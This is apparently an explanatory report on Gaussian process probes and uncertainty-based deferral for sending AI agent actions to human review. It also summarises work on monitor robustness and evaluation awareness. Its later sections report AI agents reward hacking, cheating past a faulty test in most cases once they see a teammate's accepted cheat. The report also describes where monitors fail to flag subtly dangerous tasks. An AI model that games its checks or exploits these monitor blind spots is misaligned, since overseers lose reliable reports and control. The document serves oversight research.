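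In *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026) tested a similar novelty check on free text. Their system predicts from a patient's notes whether a doctor would suspect HIV. It defers when the prediction is ambiguous or when the notes are too far from past cases, measured by Mahalanobis distance in a neural network's features. The table gives each check's results on patients from the same hospital. The F2 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed cases more than false alarms.

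| Check | Acceptance rate | F2 score on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 98.8% | 0.83 |
| Ambiguity only | 92.6% | 0.90 |
| Both | 91.3% | 0.91 |

Letting the model decide every case gave an F2 score of 0.81 to 0.84, depending on the version, and deferring based on distance alone hardly improved on that. The researchers set the distance threshold to pass about 99% of correctly classified familiar cases, so a pass rate of 98.8% mostly means that few of the new patients were unusual. We can infer little from this result about how the check would do at another hospital, but it suggests that in ordinary use most errors occur on familiar cases, where a GP's posterior variance would also be low.

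### Gaussian process probes

A probe is a small model that predicts something from a larger model's activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations. In *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) replaced the weighted sum with a GP, so that the probe also estimates how uncertain its predictions are.

The method starts with a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities. Wang and colleagues used Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. Before the probe has any labels, the method therefore assumes that each case is probably a clear yes or a clear no, with both equally likely.

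A GP can't represent a Beta distribution directly, so the method uses two GPs, one for evidence of yes and one for evidence of no. A variable with a Beta distribution equals t₁/(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are independent Gamma variables. The method approximates each Gamma variable by one whose logarithm is Gaussian, and models the two logarithms, f₁ and f₂, as GPs. The predicted probability of yes is then

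1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = f₁ − f₂

With the 0.1 prior, f₁ and f₂ each have a variance of ln(1/0.1 + 1), or 2.40, so f starts with a variance of 4.80.

A yes label changes the target distribution for that case to Beta(5.1, 0.1), because Wang and colleagues gave each label a strength of 5. The method converts this distribution into one observation of each GP, with a noise variance of 0.18 for f₁ and 2.40 for f₂. A no label swaps the values for the two GPs. The standard formulas then give the posterior without the Laplace approximation that the lung system uses. The table shows the result for a new case with the same activations as the labelled ones.

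| Labels so far | Predicted probability of yes | Variance of f |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4.80 |
| One yes | 98% | 1.37 |
| Two yes | 99% | 0.89 |
| One yes, one no | 50% | 0.31 |

The first and last rows have the same prediction for different reasons. The probe's training data contains nothing similar to the first case, but it does contain cases similar to the last, on which reviewers disagreed. An ordinary classifier would give 50% for both. Wang and colleagues use the variance of f as a novelty score, with high variance indicating an unfamiliar input.

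The last two rows also show that a threshold on this variance would not be enough. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule would defer the case two reviewers agreed on and accept the one they disagreed on. It would need a second condition on the predicted probability to send the disputed case to a person.

Similarity comes from a cosine kernel:

kernel value = v × (a·a′ + 1) / √((|a|² + 1)(|a′|² + 1))

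Here a and a′ are the activations of two cases, a·a′ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and v is the prior variance of 2.40. The kernel is v times the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations, with a 1 added to the end of each. Because it measures direction rather than distance, it treats two cases as almost identical if one has activations ten times as large as the other's but in the same proportions.

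An input in exactly the opposite direction also gets a low variance. Its kernel value is −v, and the variance formula squares the kernel values, so the variance falls by as much as it would for a perfect match. In effect, the GP is built on the assumption that opposite inputs have opposite labels, which makes sense for a linear classifier but is risky for a rule meant to detect unfamiliar tasks.

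### Ten labels and images of random noise

Wang and colleagues tested the probe on image networks, not language models. In computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, the probe needed about ten labels to learn whether the floor, the wall or the object had a warm or a cool colour. An ordinary linear probe needed about the same number, but the GP probe gave better uncertainty estimates. When the researchers randomly changed half of the yes labels to no, the GP probe's predictions centred on 50%, as they should, while an ensemble of 100 linear probes gave extreme probabilities once it had eight or more labels.

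Ten labels are enough only if the network already separates the cases. In a network trained to distinguish only colours, every kind of probe did much worse on size and shape. A language model's activations may separate polite requests from rude ones very clearly, but safe database commands from destructive ones less clearly. Ten labels might then be enough for the first distinction, while hundreds might be too few for the second.

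The novelty test was also easy, because the familiar inputs were ordinary images and the unfamiliar ones were uniform random noise. The GP's variance distinguished the two about as well as the best of the other methods. But a reviewer of AI models needs to catch subtler differences. Suppose reviewers have approved many actions in which an assistant refunds a customer, and the assistant now proposes to change the bank account that receives the refund. Most of the task and its wording are familiar, and the dangerous change may be only a few words long.

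### Fifty labels in 4,096 dimensions

With the cosine kernel, the GP is a distribution over linear functions of the activations. If we ignore noise, each labelled case removes the uncertainty along one direction. When a layer has 4,096 activations, 50 labels cover at most 50 of 4,096 independent directions, and a new case in a random direction keeps on average

1 − 50/4,096 = 98.8%

of its prior variance. If activations really pointed in random directions, almost every case would look new and the rule would defer nearly everything. Halving the variance would take 2,048 labels.

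Real activations are more concentrated than that, and the rule's usefulness depends on how concentrated they are. Suppose 95% of each activation's squared length lies in 20 directions that all tasks share, with the rest spread evenly. Fifty labels cover those 20 directions fairly well, and the variance for a routine task falls to roughly 8% of its prior value. If 10% of the squared length of a new kind of task's activation lies in a direction that no labelled task has used, the variance falls only to roughly 17%, and a threshold of 12% would send the task for review. But if a dangerous task differs from routine ones only in its mix of the 20 shared directions, its variance stays at about 8% and the rule accepts it without review.

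Checking the rule takes more labels than fitting it. As in dosing, ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 accepted cases without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. That is a lot of cases for people to review, but a 1% failure rate is high when a model has 10,000 accepted actions a day, because it would mean 100 failures daily.

### A Gaussian process that refers robot tasks

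The closest test of the rule on an AI agent comes from robotics. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) used a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They fitted a GP with a squared exponential kernel to the model's activations on about 1,500 starting scenes from its training demonstrations. When the posterior variance for a new starting scene was high, they handed the task to a stronger model, which stood in for a human helper.

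The table shows how much the rule improved on referring tasks at random. A score of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is as good as knowing in advance where the stronger model would do better. The first column averages tests from before and after the robot's model received extra training, and the second covers only tests from after the training.

| Rule for referring | Across ten tasks | Within the same task | Within a task, with altered inputs |
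|---|---|---|---|
| GP on the combined images and text | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GP near the action output | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Disagreement between two models | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | 0 | not tested |

Across tasks, the GP did well without requiring a second model to be trained, but counting the demonstrations of each task worked just as well. The GP had mainly learned which tasks the training data covered. That is still useful, because nobody can count demonstrations for a task that has no name yet. Within a task, the GP did little better than chance, partly because the same model often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another from the same starting scene.

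The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers altered the inputs by, for example, blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction. Here the GP was useful within a task too, and it detected some subtle changes. When the instruction named objects from another task that were missing from the scene, the GP near the action output separated these cases perfectly from normal ones, even though the words and the scene were each familiar. It largely missed a three-centimetre error in the robot's reported position.

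According to Keller and colleagues, the main limitation is that unfamiliar input does not necessarily harm performance. Mild noise in the camera images raised the variance but did not reduce success, while some changes that the GP detected only moderately well cut the success rate by about 40 percentage points. Referral also helps only if the helper does better than the original model, and the stronger model used as the helper did 9 points worse when something partly hid the target object. The experiment involved no people, and it favoured referral because the stronger model had trained on the same kinds of altered input.

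Keller and colleagues could use 1,500 cases because computing the posterior variance doesn't require labels. A developer could likewise fit a GP to thousands of unreviewed language-model tasks, and the variance would fall. But a low variance would then mean only that the data included similar tasks, not that anyone had approved the model's actions on them. A GP used to decide what needs review should therefore be fitted only to reviewed cases.

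### Agents that defer during a task

Many AI agents work through a task in dozens of steps and could defer at any of them. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReDAct* with two language models and no GP. A smaller model proposes each action, and a larger one takes over that step when the smaller model's token probabilities indicate too much uncertainty. In a text-based game of household tasks, deferring about 15% of steps matched the performance of the larger model working alone.

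Random deferral did nearly as well as deferral based on uncertainty. The smaller model, Qwen3-80B, succeeded in 68% of games alone, 81% with help from GPT-5.2 on its most uncertain steps, and 77% with help on random steps at the same target rate. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 78%. These figures have standard deviations of one to three points. Most of the gain therefore came from occasional help from a better model, and only a few points came from using uncertainty to choose the steps.

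This is probably because the uncertainty score identifies wrong steps only moderately well. GPT-5.2 judged about 36% of steps to be wrong, and a wrong step had a higher score than a correct one 71% of the time. If the scores for both kinds of step follow bell curves of equal width, deferring the most uncertain 15% of steps would catch only about 27% of the wrong ones. That might be enough when the agent is stuck in a loop in a game, but not when it could delete a database.

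Deferral also changed the scores. The researchers had set the threshold on games that the smaller model played alone. The larger model's actions led to different situations, so the share of deferred steps drifted somewhat from the target. A person who corrects an agent halfway through a task would have the same effect.

An agent's stated confidence is no better a guide. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the task.

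Lin and colleagues also show that an agent can be calibrated at each step without being calibrated for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, all ten steps are correct about 60% of the time. If the steps fail only together, because of a misunderstanding at the start, all ten are correct 95% of the time. The steps are equally well calibrated in both cases. A GP with a variance for each step would have the same problem, so its designer would need to label whole tasks as well as steps.

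### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Language-model developers already use probes to decide which requests need a closer look. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends the request to a larger language model when the score is in between, which happened in about 8% of cases. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

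Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. New probe designs handled the longer inputs, but coping with a broad range of other input changes also required more varied training data. The deferral rule sends only requests with middling scores to the larger model, so a long request that the probe wrongly scores as clearly harmless never gets there. A GP's variance could in principle flag that request as unfamiliar, but Kramár and colleagues did not test a GP.

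Even switching from one set of maths problems to another can weaken a probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 63 for standard probes in such a test, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes that used each case's similarity to a fixed set of reference examples scored 75. Since a GP also works from similarities to past cases, it might share some of this advantage.

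Sometimes the probe has learned the wrong feature. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes for true statements failed on negated statements, perhaps because the probes had learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the training data. A GP with 50 labels could fail in the same way. If every acceptable answer in its data was long and polite, a wrong answer that is also long and polite gets a low variance and a favourable prediction.

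### When the developer retrains the model

Retraining changes the model's activations, so kernel values between a new case and cases stored before retraining may be a very poor measure of their similarity.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how updating two small open models affects linear probes. The probes detected four things, including harmful requests and personal information. Duan kept the probes unchanged and counted how often a probe's AUC, which runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect, fell by 0.05 or more after an update. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision caused such a drop in about 2% of cases, and fine-tuning (further training on new examples) caused one in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes related to refusals least.

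Duan repaired the damage by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without using any labels. This restored all 111 of the degraded probes in the repair test. Some updates also do less harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can carry over to reasoning models derived from the original, and that the activations had barely changed in some reinforcement-learning versions. These results are for linear probes, and a GP's variance may be more fragile because it depends on similarities in every direction, not just the one that a linear probe uses.

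The safest course is to run the old texts through the new model and refit. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, recommends this for linear probes when the labelled texts are still available, because it takes few resources. Keller and colleagues refitted their GP after every round of training, which took about one minute of computing for the faster version.

Old labels are a harder problem. A label marking a request as harmful stays valid after the model is updated, because the request hasn't changed. But a label marking an answer as acceptable describes the old model, and the new one may answer differently, so reviewers must start again. At 50 labels a week, collecting the 299 clean cases takes six weeks, so a developer who updates the model every month never has enough.

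### When behaviour changes and the model doesn't

A model can also behave differently in tests and in real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes linear probes trained to distinguish the two situations using a model's activations. Suppose reviewers have labelled only test cases. If the activations in real use differ clearly from those in tests, the GP's variance rises and the rule defers most real cases, which is safe but takes up a lot of reviewers' time. If the activations look the same in the layer that the GP uses, the variance stays low and the rule relies on labels that no longer apply. This second case is equivalent to response shift in dosing. Reviewers should therefore take at least some of their labels from real use.

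Other agents can change a model's behaviour too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule against cheating. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. With the same model and rule, 94% cheated when they shared a record of their teammates' work and saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

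If a developer had labelled only the work of single agents, nearly all the labels would have been good. A GP could detect the change only if the shared record moved the activations away from those of the labelled cases. Vaid found some sign that it does. In a small open model, a linear probe measured how closely the activations resembled those of an agent with permission to cheat, on a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for explicit permission. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49. This result comes from one model and a probe built for this purpose, and Vaid didn't test a GP.

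Sending the cheat to a reviewer doesn't fully prevent other agents from copying it either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. A human reviewer who rejects an action should probably also remove it from that record.

A count of clean cases is also weaker evidence when cheating spreads between agents, because the calculation assumes that failures are independent. Suppose agents work in teams of 16, and either the whole team cheats or nobody does. Reviewing one action from each of 304 agents then gives information about only 19 teams. If none of them cheated, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only cheating rates above about 15%. If failures were independent, the same review would rule out rates above about 1%.
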